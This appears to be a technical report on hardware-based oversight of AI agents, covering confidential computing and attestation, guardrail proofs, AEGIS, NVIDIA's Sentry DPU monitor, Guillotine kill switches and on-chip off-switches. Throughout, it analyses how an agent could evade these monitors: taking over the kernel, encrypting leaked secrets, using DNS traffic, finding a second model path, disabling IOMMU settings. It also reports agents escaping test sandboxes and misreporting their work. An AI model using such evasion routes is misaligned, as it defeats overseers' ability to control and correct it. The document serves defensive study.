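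### Confidentiality against inspection

The processor blocks a safety monitor on the host just as it blocks a dishonest administrator. Asad and Grunseid ran into this problem when they tried to measure which operations were taking time. NVIDIA's GPU tracing tools turn off in confidential mode so that protected data can't leak through them, and precise timers are restricted for the same reason. The researchers had to turn on a debug mode to time individual commands.

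Suppose an operator puts the coding agent from the running example, its harness, the publishing script and .env inside a confidential virtual machine. This protects the database password from the cloud provider, but it also stops virtual machine introspection from working, so a tool on the host can't search the agent's memory for the password.

The host can still shut down the virtual machine. Because the agent's network packets pass through the host, it can also refuse connections to unapproved addresses and measure how much data leaves. These controls can't distinguish a clean report from one that leaks data, since both go to the same approved web service in encrypted form.

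The operator could load ActPlane, the label-tracking check, into the guest kernel before the agent starts. Attestation could then show that the virtual machine started with this kernel and the .env rule in place. However, ActPlane and the agent would run in the same TEE, so an agent that took over the guest kernel could still clear the labels, and the encryption would keep the host from seeing the change.

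An owner can try to let a monitor on the host see inside a virtual machine again by allowing debugging. AMD's policy for the virtual machine specifies whether debugging is allowed, and the attestation report records the choice. But allowing it gives the same access to anyone else who controls the host.

An operator could leave the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and put a publishing gateway in a TEE. The script sends its report to the gateway, which searches the report for the password and forwards it to the web service if the search finds nothing. An agent that took over the host could not change the gateway's rules, but it could try to post the report directly to the web service.

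Attestation can prevent this. The operator withholds the web service's access key until the gateway has proved which code it runs, then gives the key only to the gateway. A direct post fails because the script has no key. The host can still switch off the TEE, but the check fails safely because nothing gets published while the gateway is stopped.

This protects the key and the rules, but it doesn't improve the search, so a password spelled out in the test names would still get through. The script could also send the password to another web service that needs no key, unless a separate control limits its connections. If the gateway relied on records from the agent's kernel, such as which files the script had opened, an agent that controlled that kernel could falsify them.

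| Arrangement | Inspecting the agent's memory | Altering the monitor from the host | Altering the monitor from the agent's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a TEE, monitor on the host | Not possible | Possible | Only by breaking out to the host |
| Monitor in a TEE, agent outside | Only with the host's cooperation | Not possible, but the host can stop it | Not possible, even with control of the host |
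| Both in one TEE | Possible | Not possible, but the host can stop it | Possible if the agent takes over the shared kernel |

### Proving that a guardrail ran

The developer of an agent offered over the internet may claim that a guardrail checks every answer. Users can't examine the developer's machine to verify this, and the developer may want to keep the agent's instructions secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to prove the claim without publishing the agent.

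The guardrail is part of an open-source wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the private agent, so the measurement does not include the agent.

When a user sends an input x, the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's control. The wrapper computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and requests an attestation document that contains both d and the wrapper's measurement m. The user then checks three things without contacting the developer again:

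- The signature leads back to the TEE's provider.
- The measurement m matches the one the user gets from the open-source wrapper.
- The value d matches the hash of the question the user asked and the answer they received.

If all three hold, the published guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer to this question, provided the TEE is sound and the wrapper has no flaws.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents. Inside the enclave, a local server is the only route to a language model, so the guardrail there checks every model input, output and tool call. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask the agent for a proof in the chat. This version signed only the response, so a dishonest developer could take an answer that the guardrail had passed for one question and present it as the answer to another.

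In tests, the user's checks caught all 10 one-line changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to a random byte of the attestation document, and all 100 changes to the response. These results confirm that the software works as intended, but any correct use of hashes and signatures should pass such tests.

They measured delay with two guardrails, each on its own set of prompts. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by web search.

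| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Generating the response | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Generating the response | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. Jin and colleagues put the average increase at 34% and attribute the delay to encryption and to network proxies inside the enclave. Individual times varied by more than half the average for responses in the first set, so the percentages are rough. The server also cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, because the enclave has to hold its whole system in memory.

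Users must trust Amazon as well as the chip, because the system runs on Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the keys. AMD's threat model, by contrast, treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker. Llama Guard and the agent's main model both ran on outside services that the wrapper called over the internet, so the proof covers the code that sent the question to Llama Guard but not the computer that answered it. Jin and colleagues leave it to each user to decide whether to trust those services.

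### A proven check can still be a bad check

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard found only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The user would still have received a valid proof each time it missed unsafe content.

A dishonest developer can deliberately design an agent whose harmful answers pass the guardrail, rather than rely on chance. The guardrail has to be open source so that users can compute its measurement, which also lets the developer study it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets around the guardrail and misleads its users, showing them a genuine proof each time.

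An agent that can run commands in the enclave may also find a flaw in the wrapper and skip the guardrail. The measurement would stay the same, because the TEE took it before the agent started running. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only text that can't execute. This would suit a chatbot, but a coding agent has to run programs to be useful.

They also want users to ask for guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends, since few users could judge the code themselves. Bicakci, who proposes attested AI evaluation of research grants, sees a similar problem with the list of approved measurements. An agency that both runs the evaluation and maintains the list can approve whatever it likes, so he prefers to have an independent body maintain it.

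In the running example, a proof could be valid but irrelevant to what the script does. If the harness ran in Jin and colleagues' enclave, the guardrail would check the agent's request to run the script and its final message that 42 tests passed, and the signed hash would cover that message. But the script would post the report through its own connection, so neither the guardrail nor the hash would cover it.

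### The gap between launch and run time

A launch measurement records the code at one moment. The launch digest doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the guest kernel. It also doesn't change if the agent writes a new script, because the measured image includes the script interpreter but not scripts added later.

A fresh nonce doesn't close this gap. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026), a draft internet standard, states that a nonce shows the machine produced the evidence for the current request, but that the measurements in that evidence may be old. A verifier that requests evidence every minute could receive 60 new signatures in an hour, all on the same launch hash.

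TDX can extend the record to code that loads after launch, but only if the software already running measures the new code accurately. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) defines a field that holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents. Software can add later measurements to other registers. In Phala's *Attestation Fields*, which documents a commercial hosting service, these registers cover the operating system's start-up and the application's configuration. The record still shows only what was loaded, and a coding agent can do both permitted and forbidden things with the same programs.

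*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) identifies the same limit in digital credentials, which can prove that a trusted process is running but cannot guarantee what it will do next.

### AEGIS: attesting behaviour against a job

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, try to close the gap by attesting an agent's actions while it works. Their system, AEGIS, is for research supercomputers, where many users share storage and a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. They focus on an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has planted. The network has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, and the agent can send data out through that connection.

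Each agent gets a profile of what its job permits. The profile covers files, network addresses and data volumes, tools, running time and memory, and data sharing between projects or agents. A user can write the profile, choose a template or let a language model derive it from the job description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the scheduler's job number, so nobody can swap in a more permissive one.

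On each machine, eBPF programs record when the agent opens, reads or writes files, makes connections, sends data or starts programs. Once a second, a collector puts these events into a signed bundle and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the bundle with the profile. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent a machine from delaying its reports. It keeps a record of activity across the cluster and raises an alert if one agent writes to a path and another reads from it soon afterwards.

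AEGIS matches its response to the severity of the violation. It can slow the agent down, take away its access to shared storage, suspend the job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks. Three used planted instructions, which came respectively from a file in shared storage, a temporary folder on a shared machine, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data in a shared place for another to send out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. This delay mostly reflects the test design, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period.

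They also replayed the attacks in a simulation to compare AEGIS with simpler tools. Network leak detection, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but it caught the compromised tool only with an optional list of known attack phrases that is off by default. A version that checked only file paths caught none. AEGIS raised no alerts in six harmless workflows with 42 actions.

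These results support combining several kinds of rule, but the evidence is thin. The team wrote all four attacks itself and ran the live tests on one machine. None of the 42 harmless actions triggered an alert, but the sample is too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. If each action had an independent 7% chance of triggering an alert, a run of 42 without any would still happen about one time in 20.

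Speed is a smaller concern. In tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. With a report every 100 milliseconds, it used 0.44%, and detection took about 50 milliseconds.

AEGIS detects violations only after they happen, because its eBPF programs attach to tracepoints and so can't refuse a call. In the live tests, the four attacks sent out a median of 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes before AEGIS detected them. These amounts are a tiny part of a genomics dataset, so AEGIS can limit bulk theft, but a 20-character database password takes up only 20 bytes and would usually be gone before AEGIS reacted.

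In the running example, AEGIS might not react, because its profile, like AgentKernel's lists, has to permit both .env and the web service, and one extra line in a report stays within any reasonable limit on data volume. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommend that people review profiles for high-risk uses.

"Attestation" also has a weaker meaning in AEGIS than in TDX or SEV-SNP. AEGIS doesn't use a TEE, and software on the monitored machine signs the evidence. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. An agent that took over the kernel could give the collector a false list of events, and the collector would sign it. Moving the collector into a TEE would protect its signing key but not the accuracy of the events, because they would still come from the compromised kernel. For network traffic,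 a separate processor on the network card could sign its own record of the packets without relying on that kernel.

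## Monitoring from a separate processor

A processor on the network card is a second computer inside the server, and an agent that has taken over the host's kernel and hypervisor would still have to break into it separately. Many servers contain another computer, which administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Their usefulness for oversight depends on the data that reaches them.

### Two computers beside the host

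A monitor is out-of-band if it works through hardware and channels that the monitored computer, the host, does not control. It has its own processor, so the host can't deprive it of computing time, and its own memory, which programs on the host can't overwrite. It runs its own operating system, so taking over the host's kernel doesn't give an agent control of the monitor. Administrators reach it over a separate management network, because an agent that found an administrator's password could otherwise log in from the host and switch the monitor off.

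The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's main board. It keeps running when the server is off, and administrators use it to read sensors, restart the machine and install firmware, the software stored in the hardware.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. To the host it looks like an ordinary network card, and often like a disk as well. A DPU can be powerful. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes NVIDIA's latest model, probably in a version that combines the company's Grace server processor with a ConnectX-9 network chip.

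| | BMC | DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Can observe | Temperature, power use, hardware faults, the console | Network packets and disk requests, and host memory with extra software |
| Can do | Restart the server, cut its power, change start-up settings | Delay, change or drop traffic |
| Data about the script's report | Practically none | Destination, size and time, and the contents if it can decrypt them |

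Sending a password doesn't change a server's temperature or power use in a way that a BMC could recognize, so a BMC can't enforce the .env rule. In oversight, it carries out decisions made elsewhere, up to cutting the power. A DPU handles the traffic, so it can help make those decisions.

### The only path to the model

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, a system that monitors agents from a DPU. In the launch post, NVIDIA (2026) cites reports from AI laboratories that agents had broken out of test environments and that some had misreported what they did. NVIDIA compares the remedy to how web browsers became safer, by isolating each page instead of relying on web developers' good intentions.

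The design spreads an agent over three kinds of hardware. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), Rubin systems run the model, Vera processors run the harness and tools inside NVIDIA's software sandbox OpenShell, and BlueField-4 DPUs run Sentry.

An agent has to call its model before each new step. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a design that puts a BlueField-4 DPU on the server's only path to that model. Each request normally contains the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls, and each reply contains the next tool call. A DPU that can decrypt this traffic therefore has nearly the same record as the harness, although it runs on separate hardware. This is an exception to the trade-off between tamper resistance and information, made possible by the DPU's position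 on the traffic path rather than an ability to interpret low-level data.

The component that inspects the traffic is DOCA Tower, which NVIDIA built on Envoy, an open-source proxy. The steps below combine NVIDIA's description, parts of which come from a summary that the company labels as AI-generated, with the usual workings of such a proxy:

1. The harness opens an encrypted connection to the model, and its packets reach the DPU.
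2. Tower ends the connection there. It presents a certificate that the harness accepts, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the model.
3. Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, compares the request with the operator's rules.
4. Tower forwards the request or refuses it.
5. The reply comes back the same way, so Tower can inspect the next tool call before the harness receives it.

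A rule for step 3 could look like this, with invented field names:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.destination == "model.internal"
    input.image_digest in data.approved_images
}
```

The rule lets a request through only if it goes to the approved model and comes from a container whose hash is on a list. It checks which software is calling but does not check the content of the call. To check content, NVIDIA offers specialised AI models that look for drift in an agent's behaviour. They can work inline, while the request waits, or on a copy of the traffic. Working on a copy adds no delay, but the request may arrive before the check has finished. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, Sentry can also verify an agent's identity and control its access to data, tools and web services.

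Decrypting an agent's conversation should take little time. *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField*, by the software company Tetrate, reports a test in which one core of the older BlueField-3 card, running the Envoy proxy, handled 6.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic per second, and 13.6 with the card's encryption hardware. A long request of 100,000 tokens, or word pieces, is about 400 kilobytes of text. At the slower rate, it would take about half a millisecond to process, while the model needs seconds to answer.

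All of this depends on the monitored path being the agent's only path to a model. In the incident Ghosh recounts, the OpenAI agent that hid traffic in name lookups was contacting an outside chatbot, so it had found a second path. An agent could also download a small model and run it on the host's own processor. And when the agent's main model runs on the same machine as the harness, traffic between them may never reach a network card.

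### Reading the host's memory

Network traffic doesn't show which program opened which file. DOCA Argus, the other main component of Sentry, gets this information from the host's memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes the procedure:

1. Argus identifies the host's Linux version and selects a map of where that kernel keeps its records.
2. It reads selected parts of the host's memory by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read main memory without running code on the host's processor.
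3. It decodes the bytes into processes, open files and connections.
4. A policy engine compares the result with its rules and sends out events, which record activity, and alerts, which call for investigation or a response.
5. After a delay that the operator sets, Argus scans again.

Argus can report each program's command-line arguments, its open files, and the address and byte count of each of its connections. It raises alerts for hidden processes, for a shell (a command-line program) under remote control, and for connections that carry more data than a set limit.

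This is introspection from another device, so the semantic gap remains. An agent that controls the host's kernel can falsify the records that Argus decodes. NVIDIA describes Sentry as "trusted even when host resources can't be trusted". That description fits Tower's network traffic rules much better than findings from the host's memory.

Scanning at intervals also leaves gaps. If Argus learns of an open file only when a scan finds it open, the chance of catching one short access is roughly

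p ≈ t / T

where t is the time the file stays open and T is the time from one scan to the next, with t shorter than T. Suppose that the publishing script has .env open for 0.1 milliseconds and that scans are 100 milliseconds apart. Argus would then catch the access about once in a thousand runs. These are invented figures, but programs do read short settings files very quickly. A kernel check at an LSM hook has no such gap.

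Argus compares a container's behaviour with the behaviour expected from its original image. This suits a web service that runs the same few programs for months. But a coding agent keeps writing and compiling new programs, and Argus raises a high-severity alert for any binary (compiled program) that was not in the original image. An operator would have to switch these alerts off or sort through many false ones. An agent could avoid this alert by writing scripts, though unusual command-line arguments can trigger a different alert.

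Argus also depends on a setting on the host. NVIDIA requires administrators to put the IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, in passthrough mode through the host's start-up configuration. An agent with full control of the host could presumably undo this setting and cut Argus off, although the sudden loss of data would be a warning. The setting can also weaken protection against other devices in the server. If the agent runs in a TEE that blocks device access, Argus can't read the agent's memory at all.

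### Quarantine within milliseconds

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary. The trigger could be a request that breaks one of Tower's rules or an alert from Argus. Argus only produces events and alerts, so another part of the system has to act on them. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German trade report, describes the response as blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication, which a DPU can do by dropping packets.

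An agent that loses contact with its model can't plan another step, but programs it has already started keep running on the host. A script that is deleting files will finish unless something on the host stops it.

The time to containment has three parts:

total delay = detection + decision + enforcement

A network chip can start dropping packets within milliseconds, so the claim is plausible for enforcement, but detection may take far longer. If Argus scans once a second, an event that it can still find afterwards waits half a second on average before the next scan starts. Even if detection and enforcement took only 5 milliseconds in total, a 10-gigabit connection could send about 6 megabytes in that time, and a 20-byte password fits into a single packet. A quarantine triggered by Argus can therefore only limit the damage, and prevention has to come from Tower, which can hold back a request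 in the traffic it handles until its rules return an answer.

NVIDIA also claims up to 20% more agent capacity with Sentry on BlueField-4, according to Help Net Security. A gain is plausible if the DPU takes over work from the host's processor, but a fair comparison would include the price of the DPU. In a post on its wider set of security tools, NVIDIA promises threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that install nothing on the host, but that ratio doesn't give the actual delay.

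Sentry was announced only in September 2026, and there appear to be no independent tests yet of these figures or of how often it misses a violation. The case for it therefore rests on its design and the vendor's word. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether the system can reliably detect and prevent unwanted behaviour, and expects the answer to depend on how operators configure their rules and whether the monitor can recognise a problem.

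### The .env rule seen from the DPU

Suppose the coding agent's harness, the project and its publishing script all run on a server with Sentry. The model replies with a tool call that names the script. Tower decrypts the reply and finds the same short command that a check in the harness would receive, so nothing in the command would cause Tower to refuse it.

The script reads .env, and Argus will probably miss the read. If a scan does catch it, the event identifies the process and the file but omits the file's contents. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* presents this as a privacy feature and states that Argus "does not access or expose user data".

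The script then posts its report, and the packets leave through the DPU. If Tower can decrypt this connection too, it can search the report for the password. The search would stop an erring agent from leaking a password that its failing test had printed in plain text. It would require a copy or fingerprint of the password on the DPU, and would miss the password if it were disguised.

An operator could in principle combine the two components with a rule that refuses connections from any process that has opened .env, since Argus identifies the process behind each open file and each connection. This would be a weaker version of what ActPlane does in the kernel, because it would miss most short file accesses and would need further records to track the password if it were copied into a second file.

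The DPU is in a better position when the agent opens .env with its own file-reading tool. The password then enters the conversation, and the harness sends it to the model with the next request. If the model runs on another machine, data from .env has already reached the network, whatever happens to the report. ActPlane would cut the harness off from its model. A proxy in Tower's position could instead replace the password with a placeholder and forward the rest of the request, if it recognised the password.

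The DPU would also be a good place for the key substitution that Tracekit Box performs on the host. Even an agent that took over the whole host would not find the web service's real access key there, and it could use the key only for requests that the proxy on the DPU accepts.

### Actions and traffic outside the monitor's reach

An agent can delete a project's files, weaken a test or plant a flaw in the code without producing any network traffic. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a claim by the security company Sysdig that network-only tools miss many such harmful actions. Sysdig also reports that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's own log. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells a competing product that works in the kernel and the harness, but its criticism of network-only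 tools is sound. Argus narrows this gap by reporting files and processes on the host, though only after the event.

Encryption creates another gap. Tower can decrypt a connection only if the program on the host accepts Tower's certificate in place of the destination's, and some programs accept only one particular certificate. The operator can refuse connections that Tower can't decrypt, but this breaks those programs. A hostile agent can evade inspection more simply by encrypting the password before putting it into the request. Tower then removes the outer encryption and finds what looks like random text. To stop this, the operator would have to block all content that the monitor can't interpret, including encrypted files that users have good reason to send.

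Argus's connection events cover only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Name lookups usually use another protocol, UDP. The DPU can filter these packets because they leave through it, but an operator who relied only on Argus's connection records would miss them.

Some links between machines may also bypass the DPU. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs in a rack, and its traffic doesn't cross a DPU, according to the technology reseller WWT. WWT says InfiniBand, a fast network for large training jobs, also runs through separate network cards instead of BlueField-4, although Argus still gathers some metadata about it. All Ethernet traffic between racks does cross a BlueField-4, according to WWT.

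NVIDIA's account of BlueField Astra, a system for managing the east-west network, partly supports this. The DPU controls how the network is set up, but customers' data moves through a separate card that NVIDIA calls a SuperNIC. The DPU can therefore control which machines may communicate without inspecting the data they exchange.

A practical reason for this division is that checking an address rule requires only a small part of each packet, whereas decryption has to process all of it. NVIDIA claims that its DPUs can enforce network and file access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. At Tetrate's better rate for one core, decrypting traffic at that speed would take about 59 cores. BlueField-4 is newer than the card Tetrate tested and should need fewer, but fully inspecting traffic between GPUs would still take a lot of processing.

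This matters if the agent's task is to train a model on many machines, but not if it only publishes test results. An agent training across machines could pass data to another server over the east-west network, and the data could leave from there. The operator would need equally strict rules at every server that can send data outside.

### The monitor as a target

To inspect encrypted traffic, Tower has to hold keys that let it impersonate other services to the host. It also handles the decrypted conversations of every agent on the server, including any passwords and private files in them. An attacker who took over the DPU could read all of this and choose an agent's tool calls by altering the model's replies. Argus runs in a privileged container on the DPU because it needs "full-system DMA reads", so a compromised DPU may also expose secrets in the host's memory that were never sent over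 the network.

The trusted computing base is large, including the DPU's hardware and firmware, a complete operating system, NVIDIA's DOCA software, Envoy, the rule engine and any AI models that classify traffic. A base this large fails Anderson's third condition, that people can analyse and test the whole check. Moving the monitor to another processor means that Tower's decisions don't depend on trusting the host, but it adds a second computer with its own flaws. The agent can feed that computer crafted input, because Tower parses the agent's requests and Argus decodes memory that the agent may control. An AI model that reads the agent's messages may also follow instructions planted in them.

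Operators have to keep all of this up to date. The Argus guide specifies minimum versions for the DPU's firmware and system image. A firmware update may require a restart, which can interrupt the server's network connection. A new kernel on the host also needs a new memory map. Argus normally generates the map itself, but if it finds no match, it reports an error and can't decode that host's activity. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide to running Argus on many servers, is for experienced administrators and engineers. The setup it describes uses the DPU's zero-trust mode, which prevents the host from reconfiguring the card. A mistake in that configuration could give the host control of the monitor.

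If Tower stops and the agent has no other path to its model, the agent halts. If Argus stops, it can send an error message, but the agent keeps running unless the operator has set that message to trigger a quarantine.

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* notes that Sentry requires supported hardware, whereas OpenShell can be extended to other companies' processors. Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the machines that run the agents and the machines that monitor them. Physical separation protects the monitor from the agent, but not from a flaw in the supplier's update process, which could affect both at once.

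## Shutting a system down through hardware

A monitor may miss a harmful action or detect it too late to block it. The operator can then still stop the whole system, and with suitable hardware this works even if the agent controls all the software on its machine. Cutting the power also works regardless of how the model would respond to a request to stop, whereas the effect of the web-page text in KILLBENCH depends on that response.

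A switch of this kind stops harmful and harmless work alike, so it works without information about what the agent is doing. But whoever decides to use it needs that information, and getting it can take much longer than cutting the power.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

As with Sentry's quarantine, stopping an agent takes three steps: detection, decision and action. If the agent performs harmful actions at a steady rate r, the number it completes before it stops is about

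N ≈ r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_act)

where the three times are the delays at each step. Suppose that an agent is wrongly deleting 10 files per second from a shared archive. The delays below are invented, but they show when a faster switch helps.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Switch | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides, slow switch | 60 s | 300 s | 5 s | 3,650 |
| Person decides, fast switch | 60 s | 300 s | 0.005 s | 3,600 |
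| Program decides, slow switch | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 5 s | 51 |
| Program decides, fast switch | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.005 s | 1 |

The fast switch saves about 50 files in both cases. This is 1.4% of the loss when a person has to investigate first, but 98% when a program detects the problem and decides at once. An operator whose staff need five minutes to decide should therefore shorten that delay before buying a faster switch.

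Automatic shutdown also acts on false alarms. If an operator runs 1,000 agents and the detector raises a false alarm about each of them once every 1,000 hours, it will wrongly stop one agent an hour on average. A person can filter out such alarms, but reviewing them lengthens the delay before a shutdown.

The estimate assumes a steady rate of actions. An agent that starts nine copies of itself could delete files ten times as fast, so a delay that was tolerable for one agent may not be tolerable for ten. It also counts all actions equally, which doesn't suit the running example, where a single request is enough to leak the password.

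### Guillotine's levels, heartbeat and votes

Guillotine, the proposed computer that gives a model and its hypervisor separate processor cores, has a different component for each step. A misbehaviour detector raises the alarm. A control console, which administrators operate and which has its own wires to the hypervisor's cores, manages the response. Kill switches act on the cables and the power supply. Mickens and colleagues define six isolation levels:

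1. **Standard.** The model can use its ports, subject to the hypervisor's normal checks.
2. **Probation.** The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records.
3. **Severed.** The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on. The hypervisor can examine their memory or send the model simulated replies from devices.
4. **Offline.** All cores lose power, including the hypervisor's, and the switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. Staff can reconnect them later.
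5. **Decapitation.** The switches damage the cables, so someone has to replace them by hand before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation.** Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, the cables and the cooling equipment.

The severed level is probably the most useful for an investigation, because ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Levels 5 and 6 make the model harder to restart than level 4 does, though they don't stop it any sooner. The added difficulty would matter if a model or its accomplices might persuade staff to plug the cables back in.

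An attacker could try to prevent a shutdown by cutting the link between the console and the hypervisor. To guard against this, the two exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. The hypervisor also forces the machine offline if it finds an error in its own software.

The heartbeat makes the system less reliable, since a damaged cable or a crashed console also stops the model. If the console sends a signal every second and the hypervisor stops the model after three are missed, the model can run for about three seconds after losing contact. Stopping it after one missed signal would shorten this to about a second, but brief faults would cause more accidental shutdowns.

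The console has seven administrators. At least five must agree to move the model to a less restrictive level, and at least three to move it to a more restrictive one. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote but can never relax it. Suppose that an attacker has bribed or deceived k of the administrators, and that all the others vote against the attacker's wishes:

- The attacker can relax the isolation if k ≥ 5.
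- The attacker can stop the others from tightening it if 7 − k < 3, which also means k ≥ 5.
- The attacker can force a shutdown if k ≥ 3.
- The attacker can stop the others from restarting the model if 7 − k < 5, which again means k ≥ 3.

Keeping a dangerous model running therefore takes five administrators, while shutting it down and keeping it off takes only three. This bias makes sense if running the model is the greater danger, but it would be a poor fit for a hospital or power grid that had come to depend on the model.

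The rule, as Mickens and colleagues state it, covers every move to a stricter level, so three administrators could also have the equipment destroyed. Requiring more votes for levels 5 and 6 would reduce this risk with little loss of safety, because three votes would still be enough to cut the power and the network.

Guillotine is a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no working version. They want inspectors to visit sites and check that operators maintain the destructive switches. Regular checks would matter because nobody can fully test such a switch without wrecking the equipment.

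### Off-switches inside the chip

Guillotine's switches work only in a building whose staff are willing to use them, so they can't stop someone who has stolen AI chips or an owner who refuses to cooperate. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building switches into the chips themselves. The chips would stop by default and need regular permission to continue, because a holder could block a remote "off" signal by keeping them offline and shielding them from radio signals.

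Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work like this:

1. Each block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance.
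5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block disables a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The random numbers prevent an owner from using the same licence twice. Each has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block received two licences a day for five years, authorisers would issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would then be about 10^−25.

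An attacker normally needs to find only one weak point, but Petrie's design is meant to force them to disable most of the blocks before they can use a locked chip. They would have to do this without damaging the working circuits beside the blocks, and the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for most common circuit-editing tools. However, a flaw that all the blocks share, or a stolen signing key, would let an attacker defeat thousands of blocks at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing key.

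The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks this comes to

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the allowance of 40,000 transistors tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. This is a fair point about circuits that detect tampering with the voltage. It has less force for circuits that hide secrets, because Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip.

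Chip designers would also have to fit thousands of extra circuits into crowded layouts, and a faulty block could disable a chip that its owner was entitled to use. Outsiders would need to inspect the design, the factory and the handling of keys before they could trust the mechanism. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which worries operators who keep their machines disconnected to prevent leaks. Petrie puts this traffic at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 128 bits each would produce 160 kilobytes.

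The system would be slow as an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. Suppose a chip in constant use needs a new licence every 24 hours, and the authoriser decides at a random moment to withhold the next one. The chip will run for another 12 hours on average, long enough for the agent in the earlier example to delete 432,000 files. Hourly licences would cut the average to 30 minutes, but a network failure of more than an hour would then stop every chip that used them.

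Someone with access to the building can cut the power within seconds, and the chips could not then restart without a licence. Embedded switches are therefore better suited to controlling who can use AI chips over weeks and months than to stopping an agent mid-task.

### Slowing the chip

An operator who is unsure whether an alarm is genuine may hesitate to shut everything down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that slow a GPU's AI work while leaving the chip running. Much of a GPU's speed depends on how quickly data reaches its calculating units, so the circuits restrict access to fast memory on the chip, either the cache that all the cores share or the smaller memory inside each core.

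Language models use this memory differently in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, and the cores reuse the same data many times. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and the cores often have to wait for data. Each restriction mainly slows one phase.

| Restriction at its strongest setting | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added storage |
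|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cache reduced to one-eighth | 80% | 3% | 5,120 bits |
| Shared cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% | 10,680 bits |
| Shared cache sends data at one-eighth of its normal rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 bits |
| Access to each core's own memory cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% | None |

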